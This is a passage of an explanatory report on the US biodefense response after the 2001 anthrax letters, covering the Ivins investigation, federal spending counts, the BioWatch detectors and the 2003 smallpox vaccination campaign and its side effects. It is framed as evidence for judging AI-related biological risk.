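# What the US response to early-2000s bioterrorism warnings cost and achieved, and what it implies for AI and biological risk

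## What was feared after the 2001 anthrax letters, and what did the US government do?

Biodefense means preventing, detecting and responding to deliberate attacks with disease-causing organisms or the toxins they make. In the United States, civilian biodefense was a minor item in the health budget until the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators and killed five people. The federal government then raised its spending on bioterrorism preparedness nearly tenfold in a year and tried to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, which no longer occurred in nature. It also set aside $5.6 billion to buy drugs and vaccines that had almost no other buyers, and paid for new laboratories to study dangerous microbes. Officials took these steps because they expected a much larger attack, which has not come. Governments and artificial intelligence companies now face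 a related choice, because many forecasters expect AI to make biological attacks easier. The US response provides a quarter-century of evidence on what acting on such a forecast can cost and achieve.

### The letters and the search for their sender

Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of grazing animals. People catch it from the bacterium's long-lived spores and hardly ever from one another. At least four envelopes containing spores went through a mail-sorting centre in Trenton, New Jersey, on 18 September and 9 October 2001 (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001*, 2002). Six people fell ill in that part of the outbreak. Four worked at the centre and the other two had handled or received mail from it, so the danger extended well beyond the addressees, who were Tom Brokaw of NBC News, the *New York Post*, and Senators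 Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Across the country, 22 people developed anthrax between 4 October and 20 November, and five of them died (National Research Council, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation*, 2011).

The FBI and the postal inspectors put 600,000 working hours into the investigation. They first tried to build a case against Steven Hatfill, a biowarfare expert who had worked for a time at the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They later dropped that case and turned to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the same laboratory. Ivins denied involvement and killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing an indictment. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, finding that Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Family members and some friends still insisted he was innocent, the San Mateo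 Daily Journal reported that month.

No court ever tested that finding, and the main doubt about it concerns the science. Investigators had collected samples of the same anthrax strain from laboratories around the world and compared their genetic variants with those in the letters. The comparison pointed to one flask at Fort Detrick. The National Research Council, which reviewed the work at the FBI's request, found the results consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently in separate cultures, a possibility the investigators had not rigorously explored. The council also said that the Justice Department had overstated the link to the flask. It wanted a closer look at samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run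 an anthrax programme. Tests on those samples had detected the strain's DNA inconsistently and found no bacteria that would grow.

The Justice Department answered that its conclusion had always rested on the whole investigation, including interviews, searches and e-mails that the reviewers had no mandate to examine. *Anthrax* (2014), a later audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, was less critical of the laboratory work. It found the contractors' genetic tests generally sound but criticised the FBI for having no common framework for developing them. So the reviewers weakened part of the case against Ivins but did not identify a better suspect. If the Justice Department is right, the attacker came from inside the US biodefense programme, which is a problem for a policy of training more people to handle such organisms.

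### Why officials expected something worse

Nobody in government knew any of this in 2001. The first letters were mailed a week after the 11 September hijackings, and some of them carried the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". The Justice Department later said that the FBI could not tell whether the two attacks were connected and worried about what might follow.

The hijackings had also made senior officials reluctant to dismiss unfamiliar threats. The CIA had warned them that al-Qaeda was planning something large, but they had underrated the threat and the attack still surprised them. In his *Remarks on Project BioShield in Bethesda, Maryland* (2003), President George W. Bush reasoned that men who would fly passengers into buildings "would not hesitate to use biological or chemical or nuclear weapons". This was a reasonable claim about intent, but there was much less evidence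 about whether such men could make the weapons.

Al-Qaeda, at least, was seriously interested in biological weapons. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's work on the subject after 2001, recounts that Osama bin Ladin declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was an Islamic duty. His *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) describes the group's anthrax project as a plot on the scale of 11 September, run personally by bin Ladin's deputy, Ayman Zawahiri. Harmouch (2026) adds that a Pakistani microbiologist, Rauf Ahmed, and a US-trained former Malaysian army captain, Yazid Sufaat, set up a laboratory and obtained anthrax strains, and that only the American invasion of Afghanistan stopped them.

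In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence failures, examined the same subject with access to classified files and gave a more guarded account. Its *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan* describes a well-organised biological programme that had run for two years at several sites and was further along than analysts had thought. One counterterrorism official admitted that the agencies had "entirely missed" its size. But the commission also noted that it was unclear how reliable the reports of isolated cultures were, and it upheld the pre-war judgment that al-Qaeda had only a limited ability to cause mass casualties. Together, these accounts are evidence of serious ambition and some early laboratory work, but not of a usable weapon.

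Smallpox frightened officials more than anthrax did, because it spreads from person to person. The United States had ended routine vaccination in 1972, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, so a generation had grown up with no immunity. Only two laboratories were known to hold the virus, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia. Officials worried that terrorists or hostile governments had obtained other samples during the disorder of the Soviet collapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy*. When President Bush announced the vaccination plan in December 2002, he said that "regimes hostile to the United States may possess this dangerous virus", but that the government had no information that an attack was imminent (*Remarks Announcing the Smallpox Vaccination Plan*, 2002). The administration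 did not publish its intelligence about these regimes, and the health workers who were to receive the vaccine never saw it.

The foreign government that worried officials most was Iraq's. United Nations inspectors had confirmed in 1995 that Iraq once produced and stockpiled biological agents. In an October 2002 estimate quoted by the WMD Commission, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons again, along with mobile facilities for making them. The commission later told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments on Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. In 2002, though, the estimate made it seem that an American invasion might provoke a smallpox attack. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison therefore urged Bush, in *Unprepared for Smallpox* (Allison 2002), not to attack Iraq until the country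 could defend itself at home, unless a threat was imminent.

Official alarm peaked in June 2003. According to Mowatt-Larssen, the government warned that month of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years.

### What the government did

There were four main responses, and they overlapped:

- Fiscal year 2002: the Department of Health and Human Services had $2.98 billion for bioterrorism preparedness, up from $305 million the year before, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005).
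- 2002 to 2004: the National Institutes of Health funded the construction of two national and nine regional "biocontainment" laboratories.
- 13 December 2002: Bush announced the smallpox vaccination plan. Civilian vaccination began on 24 January 2003 and had almost stopped by that summer, on its way to a total of about 40,000 people, as the Institute of Medicine recounts.
- 21 July 2004: Bush signed the Project BioShield Act, which he had proposed in January 2003.

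The smallpox campaign, which set out to vaccinate people before any attack or any case of the disease, shows most clearly how the fear turned into policy. In June 2001, the expert panel that advises the government on vaccines had judged that the risk of exposure was too low for the benefits of doing this to outweigh the vaccine's complications. A year later, after the letters, the same panel favoured vaccinating at most 20,000 designated responders. By October 2002, it had accepted vaccinating about 500,000 people.

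The Institute of Medicine collected two explanations for the jump. John Modlin, who chaired the panel, said that its assumptions had changed. The panel had first assumed that a few designated hospitals would take all smallpox patients, but hospitals resisted being designated, and sick people would go to the nearest emergency department anyway. Vaccinating a team of about 100 at each of some 5,100 hospitals comes to roughly half a million people. Paul Offit, the panel member who dissented, had the sense that "the course was already set". In July, three months before the panel raised its figure, the *New York Times* had reported a government plan for half a million vaccinations. Julie Gerberding, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also said that the country was now considering war and that "the context has changed a bit". Modlin's arithmetic is reasonable given its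 assumptions, but the order of events suggests that the number came before the reasoning.

The final plan went well beyond what the panel had endorsed. After the first half-million, it would offer the vaccine to up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and then to any member of the public who insisted on having it. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly wanted widespread vaccination before any attack, while the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, preferred to wait for a safer vaccine. Bush was concerned about fatal complications and stopped short of recommending vaccination for everyone. None of them publicly gave a numerical estimate of the chance of an attack. The Institute of Medicine called this combination of a known vaccine risk and an unmeasurable threat "deeply problematic".

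Project BioShield addressed a different problem, the lack of a market for medical countermeasures, which are drugs, vaccines, antitoxins and diagnostic tests for use against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. Companies had little reason to make countermeasures for diseases that almost nobody in the country caught, and Bush complained in 2003 that the two main drug therapies for anthrax came from factories abroad. His remedy was to promise the money in advance. In *Remarks on Signing the Project BioShield Act of 2004*, he described a commitment of $5.6 billion over ten years, faster research grants (about six months to process instead of 18 to 24) and a new power for the Food and Drug Administration to release promising but unapproved medicines in an emergency. The purchases would go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines and supplies for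 emergencies, which had existed under another name since 1999.

The new research money led to new laboratories, because scientists needed secure rooms for the work. Bush said that biodefense research funding at the National Institutes of Health had risen thirtyfold since 2001. Fauci, Touchette and Folkers (2005), in *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, wrote that the attacks had "propelled" the government into expanding this research. Anthony Fauci ran the institute that paid for much of it. American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, according to how dangerous their microbes are. Level 1 is roughly that of a school teaching laboratory. At level 4, which is for lethal agents that often have no treatment, staff work in sealed suits or through sealed cabinets. Laboratories at level 3 or 4 (BSL-3 or BSL-4) are called high-containment laboratories. Much of the new work involved select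 agents, which are pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, whose possession and transfer US law restricts.

Terrorist groups kept experimenting with chemical and biological weapons after 2001, but their efforts stayed crude, mostly chlorine bombs and failed attempts at ricin. No mass-casualty biological attack has occurred in the United States or anywhere else.

So the precautions must also be judged by their effects beyond protection against an attack. Their financial cost is the easiest to measure. There was also direct harm, since the smallpox vaccine can injure recipients, and every additional laboratory is another place where an accident can happen. It is harder to measure what the same money, staff and attention would have achieved elsewhere, but state and local health agencies protested at once that smallpox vaccination was taking funds meant for general preparedness.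 Other effects are beneficial even without an attack. Bush promised in 2003 that BioShield would yield insights into "many other diseases", and a laboratory or vaccine bought out of fear of an attack may still be useful in a natural outbreak.

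## How much did the United States spend on biodefense, and on what?

For many years after the anthrax letters, the federal government kept no complete account of its biodefense spending. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) noted that neither the White House budget office nor Congress was officially tracking such programmes as a whole. The commonly cited figures come from outside analysts who went through the departments' budgets line by line and decided for themselves which items counted as biodefense.

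The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) shows the surge in biodefense spending most clearly. The US fiscal year (FY) runs from October to September and is named for the year it ends. FY2001 closed just before the anthrax cases came to light, so its spending serves as the baseline.

| Fiscal year | Total ($ billion) | Health and Human Services | Project BioShield |
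|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | 0.3 | – |
| 2002 | 5.0 | 3.0 | – |
| 2003 | 5.6 | 4.0 | – |
| 2004 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 2005 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 4.1 | – |
| 2007 (estimate) | 6.2 | 4.0 | – |
| 2008 (request) | 6.8 | 4.2 | – |

Spending nearly quadrupled in the first year, and most of the increase went to the health department. It peaked in FY2005 partly because Congress released $2.5 billion for BioShield that year, to be used over several years, and the Postal Service received a one-off $503 million. Without those two items, spending stayed at roughly $6.5 billion a year from FY2004. Research received about $20 billion over the whole period, more than 40% of the total, including $1.9 billion for laboratory buildings.

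At the FY2001 rate, the government would have spent about $9.3 billion on biodefense over the seven years from FY2002 to FY2008. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's figures for those years add up to $47 billion. The difference, nearly $38 billion, is a rough estimate of what the alarm over bioterrorism added to the budget. A year later, the centre's running total had reached $57 billion, including the request for FY2009 (*Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense*, 2008).

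### The $79 billion total and what it contains

The longest series of spending estimates comes from what was then the UPMC Center for Health Security in Baltimore. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, by Sell and Watson, puts civilian biodefense funding at $78.8 billion for FY2001 to FY2014, including $6.7 billion for the last year that was only a budget request. It also separates programmes that dealt solely with deliberate biological threats to civilians from those that had other purposes too.

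| Department | All civilian biodefense, FY2001–14 ($ billion) | Biodefense alone ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 51.7 | 1.3 |
| Homeland Security (including most of BioShield) | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| Defense | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| All others | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 78.8 | 13.9 |

Multi-purpose measures, which also help against natural outbreaks, accidents or other harms, received $64.9 billion, or 82% of the total. These measures included the health department's largest budget lines. Its infectious disease institute received $17.2 billion for research on biodefense and emerging diseases, and state and local health agencies received $10.3 billion for preparedness. Hospitals received about $5 billion in grants to help them cope with a sudden rush of patients from any cause.

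The cost of the response depends on what Congress would have funded if it had not feared an attack. This table does not measure that, because Sell and Watson sorted programmes by their stated goals. It therefore supports two readings. A critic can argue that the United States spent $79 billion on an attack that never came, and a defender can reply that spending on bioterrorism alone was about $1 billion a year, or a little over $3 per American, and that the rest strengthened public health.

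By that standard, $13.9 billion is too low. It excludes the Strategic National Stockpile as multi-purpose, for example, although the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which ran the stockpile, placed a single order for $405 million of anthrax vaccine in 2008. The figure also includes some money that served broader purposes, because it counts all of BioShield's fund, from which the government later moved $137 million to pandemic influenza and $304 million to the infectious disease institute. Alarm about bioterrorism probably led to spending closer to the larger total, because the health department's big biodefense programmes had been very small before 2001.

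The $78.8 billion total appears to include more than $1 billion counted twice. For several years, the government paid for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department's office for developing medical countermeasures, by transferring money out of the BioShield fund. Sell and Watson list the whole fund under Homeland Security and also list BARDA's budget under the health department.

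### Why the counts disagree

For FY2001 to FY2005, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $28.6 billion in biodefense spending, and Sell and Watson counted $24.4 billion. Two differences in what they included explain nearly all of the gap. About $3 billion of it arises because the centre included military equipment, such as protective suits and detectors for troops, while Sell and Watson left out programmes that only served soldiers. The centre also included $1.3 billion for the Postal Service, which Sell and Watson did not list.

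Both excluded spending solely on pandemic influenza, although preparing for a pandemic also helps against a contagious weapon. The influenza spending in the centre's supplementary table came to nearly $8 billion. Both also excluded general emergency programmes whose stated aims did not mention biological attack. When biological work could not be separated from chemical or radiological work, the centre counted all of it.

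Depending on these choices, the highest figure for FY2007 spending is about twelve times the lowest. *Avoiding the Plague*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, put it at about $8 billion. The arms control centre's figure was $6.2 billion and Sell and Watson's was $5.5 billion, of which only $646 million was for biodefense alone. Cumulative totals also vary. *Biosurveillance* (Kman and Bachmann, 2012) said the country had allocated "almost $32 billion" since 2001, roughly half of what Sell and Watson's tables show through FY2011.

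Later analysts used broader definitions. Watson and Watson estimated that "health security" programmes would cost $12.9 billion in FY2017, but a fifth of that was for nuclear and radiological threats and only about 13%, or $1.7 billion, was specifically for bioterrorism. Any figure for "biodefense spending" should therefore be given with the source of the count. None of these totals is adjusted for inflation, so they understate spending in the early years in today's dollars.

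### How little went to prevention

Nearly all of this money was for detecting an attack or dealing with its consequences. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that only $874 million, less than 2% of its total for FY2001 to FY2008, was for stopping states and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. About nine-tenths of that went to work abroad, mainly in the former Soviet Union, where American officials helped to secure collections of dangerous pathogens and find peaceful jobs for weapons scientists. The rest paid for export controls and for the rules on select agents. Funding for prevention grew after FY2001, when it was 3% of a much smaller budget, but the rest of the budget grew faster.

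The centre favours arms control and thought the share far too small. The percentage alone doesn't show that, because guarding a few laboratories costs much less than buying vaccine for a country of 300 million people. The count also leaves out intelligence agencies and military operations, though both can stop a weapons programme. And by 2007, the Defense Department was scaling back its biological work in Russia because the Russian government would not cooperate, not for lack of money. Still, the government was spending very little on controlling access to dangerous strains and expertise, even though the al-Qaeda programme in Afghanistan depended on obtaining strains and trained people, and the anthrax letters probably came from an American laboratory.

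### BioWatch

BioWatch was one of the longest-running and most troubled programmes that served biodefense alone. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched it in 2003 to detect biological agents released into the air early. Hundreds of units collect air in public places in dozens of urban areas, according to Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog group that has criticised the system. Local workers take the samples to a laboratory, which tests them for a handful of agents. Most treatments work best when they start early, as Kman and Bachmann point out, so detecting a release a day or two before sick people reach hospital could save many lives. Sell and Watson found that BioWatch cost between $78 million and $115 million a year from FY2007 to FY2014, $747 million in all.

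A detector of this kind has to be very sensitive, or it will miss an attack. But making it more sensitive usually makes it less specific, meaning it gives more false alarms, each of which can set off an expensive public health response. The rarity of attacks makes the problem much worse. A system in 30 cities that gave a false result on only one day in a thousand in each city would still raise about eleven false alarms a year. No terrorist has released a biological agent over an American city since BioWatch began, so any attack warning it has given was false.

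DHS tried to replace the manual system with an automated one, Generation 3, whose units would analyse the air as well as collect it. The administration requested no money for Generation 3 in the FY2014 budget, and DHS cancelled it in April 2014. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) advised DHS not to upgrade the existing system until the department had reliably established what it could already do, and DHS generally agreed. The government's main detection network had been operating for twelve years without reliable evidence of what kind of attack it would detect.

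The next attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century, was meant to combine sensors with software that would look for anomalies in the air and alert officials sooner. In 2021, GAO's *Biodefense* said the program was at an early stage and its technologies had not yet been chosen. DHS management then paused it until its capabilities had been assessed (Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*). The department's inspector general found that BioWatch did not cover the whole country, could detect only a limited range of threats and no longer held routine large-scale exercises (Defense Daily's *DHS IG Identifies Shortcomings In DHS Bio-Threat Detection Program*).

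Al Mauroni, an analyst who has followed these programmes for two decades, thought a November 2026 *New York Times* article left out much of the story when it blamed a lack of funding for the failure to modernise BioWatch. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, recalls that national laboratories put the original system together in a hurry, that DHS later lacked the means to test what industry offered, and that Congress deliberately held the department back. GAO's findings fit his account better than the newspaper's, since even with more money DHS would not have known whether the samplers worked. Mauroni also writes that nobody wanted to close a system that might one day detect a real attack: "Then where would the blame fall?" This applies well beyond BioWatch, because an official who closes a weak programme bears the risk if an attack follows, but hardly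 anyone suffers for keeping it open.

BioWatch still runs in more than 30 cities. In its FY2026 request, the administration proposed breaking up the office that manages BioWatch and spreading its work across the Department of Homeland Security. In its FY2027 request, it instead proposed moving the office, with BioWatch intact, into the federal cybersecurity agency (HSToday's *Trump FY2027 Budget Proposes Record Homeland Security Boost, $1.5T Defense Spending Surge*). In spring 2026, the department offered local agencies $10 million to collect samples and deliver them to laboratories (Sweetspot's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program*).

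DHS is also looking for algorithms that can pick out unfamiliar organisms from the genetic material in environmental samples. In November 2026, it named eight finalists in a contest for such algorithms worth nearly $1 million (Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026)). Its stated reason is that traditional detection is "not sufficient" once people can design biological threats by computer. But detection was limited from the start, because the samplers look only for a short list of known agents.

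### Waste and need at the same time

In 2007, CSBA analysts suggested adding $1 billion to $5 billion a year to the biodefense budget, mostly to develop medical countermeasures, and especially treatments that work against many different agents. They suggested this even though they estimated that spending had already risen by 330%, after inflation, since before the 2001 attacks, and accepted that "a significant amount of waste and inefficiency" had come with so rapid an increase. They also thought that some people had exaggerated how easily terrorists could use biological weapons to kill on a large scale.

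These positions are consistent, because agencies that receive several times their old budget in a single year will spend some of it badly, and the most important gaps may remain open afterwards. CSBA thought that moving money between programmes could close some of those gaps, but not all. Its argument is weaker in its premise that planners should assume at least one terrorist group would acquire the means for a mass-casualty biological attack and would want to carry one out. A reader who thinks this unlikely has much less reason to accept the extra billions, and the wide range shows that the analysts could tie a sum of money to the threat only loosely. Their preference for broad treatments is easier to defend, because such drugs would also be useful against natural disease.

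### Biodefense budgets since 2022

The government eventually produced its own count because Congress required one. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) gave totals of $12.1 billion for FY2022 and $11.3 billion requested for FY2023, across 16 departments and agencies. These totals excluded classified work, emergency money for COVID-19 and a separate request for $88.2 billion in pandemic preparedness funds. They were about twice Sell and Watson's last figures, but they also used a wider definition of biodefense, which now included $1.2 billion at the foreign aid agency. Agencies estimated the biodefense share of programmes that were only partly biodefense.

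The official count is rough. More than a quarter of the FY2023 request, $2.9 billion, fell into no category. The report's text lists prevention as 6% of the total, but the $264 million in its table is a little over 2%. OMB conceded that its categories were dated, overlapped, and did not reflect how agencies build their budgets.

The most reliable recent figures are for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that manages BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile. The FY2025 and FY2026 amounts below come from ASPR's operating plan (2026), and the FY2027 amounts come from its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

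| $ million | FY2025 | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 315 | 308 | 308 |
| ASPR total | 3,635 | 3,693 | 3,337 |

For FY2026, the administration sought to cut BARDA by about $361 million and BioShield by $100 million, but Congress gave both slightly more than before. The FY2027 request again proposes cutting both, although about $105 million of the BARDA cut would only move salaries and expenses to another budget line. The request would also end the $240 million hospital preparedness grants, which serve several purposes and date from the original surge. A line named "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" would grow from $10 million to $327 million, although most of the increase appears to be for making drug ingredients in the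 United States.

Federal health agencies, however, say they need more money. In an official estimate released in July 2026, they put the need for countermeasures at $53.5 billion from FY2027 to FY2029, against about $20 billion if budgets stay flat. BARDA alone would receive $33.2 billion instead of $5.3 billion (CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*). The agencies would also spend this money, so their estimate is better evidence of their priorities than of the right amount. The largest sum for any single threat would go to pandemic influenza, followed by drugs against resistant infections. ASPR (2026) explains that the government's analyses now rank emerging respiratory diseases and antimicrobial resistance as the highest priorities.

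## What happened when health workers were offered smallpox vaccine in 2003?

The smallpox campaign was cheap by the standards of the biodefense budget, but the federal government asked healthy people to accept a medical risk for protection against an attack that might never come. It wanted to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers within 30 days of starting in January 2003. By the end of July 2004, only 39,579 civilians had received the vaccine, and the campaign had nearly stopped.

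The vaccine contains a live virus, vaccinia, which is related to the smallpox virus and gives immunity to it but cannot cause smallpox. Until the vaccination site heals, vaccinia can spread to other parts of the body or to other people, and it is especially dangerous to those with eczema or weak immune systems. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a review of the campaign's first ten weeks, reports, based on data from the 1960s, that between 14 and 52 of every million people vaccinated for the first time had serious, potentially life-threatening reactions, and one or two died. Doctors accepted that risk while smallpox, which kills about 30% of those who catch it, was still spreading, but in 2003 no one had the disease. Vaccination within three days of exposure also prevents smallpox in most people or makes it milder, so a nurse could reasonably decide to wait for the first case.

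### Where the target came from

The government's vaccine panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), had accepted the figure of 500,000 in October 2002, after first favouring far fewer. Its chairman, John Modlin, acknowledged that it was a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*. He and officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stressed at the time that the make-up of each hospital's team mattered more than the total. Federal health officials still made the estimate their target for the first phase of the plan President Bush announced in December.

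In that phase, hospital and public health teams would receive the vaccine so that they could investigate an outbreak, care for the first patients and vaccinate everyone else. The second phase would extend the offer to as many as 10 million other workers. The third would begin in 2004, for members of the public who insisted on being vaccinated, and would use a newer vaccine that regulators had not yet approved. ACIP had explicitly opposed offering vaccine to the public while there was no smallpox.

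The CDC left the details to 62 state, territorial and local governments, which had less than three weeks to write their plans. It told them what kinds of workers each team should include but not how many teams or people they needed. GAO found that the 54 plans the CDC had approved ranged from 81 to 8,772 vaccinations per million residents. The CDC then set the national target by adding up these local targets. Nobody had publicly worked out how many vaccinated people the country would need to contain an outbreak.

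### The collapse

On 24 January 2003, four doctors in Connecticut became the first civilians to receive the vaccine. No other state vaccinated anyone that day, and more than half of the 62 governments had not yet ordered any vaccine. These running totals come from GAO and the Institute of Medicine:

| Date | Civilians vaccinated | Share of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2003 | 4 | – |
| 21 February 2003 | 7,354 | 1.5% |
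| 14 March 2003 | nearly 22,000 | 4.4% |
| 4 April 2003 | 31,297 | 6.3% |
| 25 July 2003 | 38,004 | 7.6% |
| 31 July 2004 | 39,579 | 7.9% |

After a slow first two weeks, between 3,000 and 5,000 people a week came forward. Even at 5,000 a week, the first phase would have taken almost two years, so the campaign was far behind schedule before any alarm about safety. On 6 March, when the first phase had barely begun, the federal government told states they could offer the vaccine to all health workers and emergency responders. This merged the first two phases and removed the natural point to stop and check the results.

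In late March, three people died of heart attacks shortly after vaccination: two women in the civilian programme and a man in the military one. All three had heart disease or risk factors for it, such as smoking. ACIP held an emergency meeting on 28 March and recommended excluding anyone with known heart disease or at least three major risk factors. Its working group also wanted to defer vaccination for everyone over 50. ACIP refused because that would have ruled out many people who had been vaccinated before and were therefore less likely to suffer the usual complications.

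Many states suspended vaccination while they waited for guidance. The number of people vaccinated each week fell below 1,500, then to a few hundred by the end of April. On 19 June, ACIP advised the government not to expand the programme to millions of emergency workers, citing at least 18 suspected cases of heart inflammation among some 37,000 civilians (PBS NewsHour's *Safe Mass Smallpox Vaccination Possible, Pentagon Reports* (2003)). The government never formally ended the campaign, but only five people received the vaccine in August 2004.

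The United States had also invaded Iraq on 19 March, and Bush declared major combat over at the start of May. As the fighting ended, the main reason people had heard for expecting a smallpox attack faded. The weekly figures cannot fully separate this effect from that of the heart deaths, but vaccination slowed abruptly while the invasion was still going on. This suggests that the heart reports set off the collapse and the end of the fighting helped make it permanent.

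### What the vaccine did to the people who took it

The main study of injuries among civilians is *Adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States, January-October 2003*, published by Casey, Iskander and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA in 2005. It covered 37,901 volunteers, about whom the government's safety monitoring system received 822 reports of illness after vaccination. The vaccine did not necessarily cause these illnesses, and most reports were of minor problems such as fever, rash and headache.

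The study classed 100 reports of adverse events as serious, about one for every 380 people vaccinated. They included 85 hospitalisations, ten life-threatening illnesses, two permanent disabilities and three deaths. Twenty-one people had inflammation of the heart muscle or of the sac around it. Another ten had ischemic events, in which too little blood reaches the heart. Six had heart attacks, two of them fatal, and four had new or worsening angina (CIDRAP News' *Study shows few serious problems among smallpox vaccinees* (2005)).

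The evidence for the two kinds of heart trouble is quite different. The vaccine probably caused heart inflammation. Vaccinated soldiers developed it significantly more often than unvaccinated ones. Doctors had earlier seen it in vaccinated Finnish recruits, and at least three cases appeared in a trial of a newer smallpox vaccine. American doctors may have missed it in the 1960s because their diagnostic tools were poorer and their data were mostly about children.

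Heart attacks, by contrast, are common enough in middle-aged people that a few will follow any vaccination campaign by chance. The rate among civilian volunteers did not appear to exceed that in comparable unvaccinated people, although the study still called the causal link "uncertain". The Institute of Medicine also cites a review of New York City death certificates that found no rise in cardiac deaths after a mass smallpox vaccination there in 1947. None of the ten ischemic events happened after cardiac screening began, but this is weak evidence that screening helped, because more than four-fifths of the volunteers had already been vaccinated by 4 April. The vaccine therefore probably did not cause the deaths that most frightened volunteers, though it did carry a real risk of a less dramatic illness.

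Officials said there had been fewer adverse reactions than they had expected, which was true of the complications known from the 1960s. There were two cases of generalized vaccinia, a rash that spreads across the body, and one of brain inflammation. No volunteer passed the vaccine virus to anyone else. Careful screening probably helped, as did the fact that more than three-quarters of the volunteers were between 40 and 64 and had been vaccinated before.

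But there were more serious reports in total than the old figures implied. The CDC had estimated about 1,000 serious but not life-threatening reactions per million vaccinations, which would be 38 among the civilian volunteers. The comparison is rough because monitors in 2003 also counted illnesses that would have happened anyway. Brian Strom, who chaired the Institute of Medicine's committee on the campaign, had warned that the historical rates were "almost surely underestimates" because they came from passive surveillance (Bioterrorism Watch's *Israel reports 4 hospitalized among 18,000 smallpox immunizations* (2003)).

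### The military programme

The Defense Department planned to vaccinate about 500,000 people. It gave 450,293 vaccinations in five and a half months, according to Sample's *Smallpox Vaccine Has "No Serious Side Effects," Military Study Concludes* (2003), an article from the military's own press service. In its busiest week it vaccinated 64,000 people, far more than the civilian programme vaccinated in total. The article's headline overstated the vaccine's safety, since the study had found 37 cases of heart inflammation.

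*Smallpox Vaccination*, GAO's second report (December 2003), describes how the military did this. The department began with a pilot among about 2,000 health workers at four sites to check its procedures and count reactions before expanding. It exempted 11% to 34% of eligible personnel, depending on the unit, mostly for skin conditions. The rest had to be vaccinated. The table compares GAO's figures with those for civilians.

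| | Civilian volunteers, January–October 2003 | Military, December 2002–October 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 37,901 | 501,946 |
| Heart inflammation | 21 (1 in 1,800) | 58 (1 in 8,700) |
| Generalized vaccinia | 2 | 34 |
| Brain inflammation | 1 | 1 |
| Virus passed to another person | 0 | 28 |

The civilian rate of heart inflammation looks almost five times as high as the military rate, but doctors had not confirmed any of the civilian cases. Monitors classed 16 as suspected and five as probable. If the vaccine caused all the cases in both programmes, vaccinating the 10 million people in the second phase would have caused between 1,200 and 5,500 cases. Most patients would probably have recovered, as the soldiers did. Even so, ACIP's reluctance to continue without evidence of a threat was understandable.

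The military programme also harmed people who never agreed to take part. One baby caught vaccinia through breastfeeding after the father, a vaccinated serviceman, infected the mother. Two independent panels examined four deaths and concluded that vaccination may have triggered one, the death of a 22-year-old reservist who had received several vaccines, including the one for smallpox.

Colonel John Grabenstein, who co-wrote the military study, thought that its results applied to civilians because the two populations hardly differed. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, was more cautious and said that the study did not show "an absolutely safe vaccine" (VOA). Fauci was right to be cautious, because soldiers are younger and healthier than hospital staff, and far fewer of them live with someone who has cancer or is recovering from a transplant. The military showed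 that mass vaccination was feasible and that screening could keep most of the known complications rare, but it could not show how to persuade volunteers because it did not need any.

### Why so few people volunteered

In two surveys of health workers in late 2002, mostly in emergency departments, 61% and 73% of respondents said they were willing to be vaccinated. Of 44 state health officials who answered another survey in June 2002, 77% favoured vaccinating response teams. People changed their minds between the surveys and the clinics.

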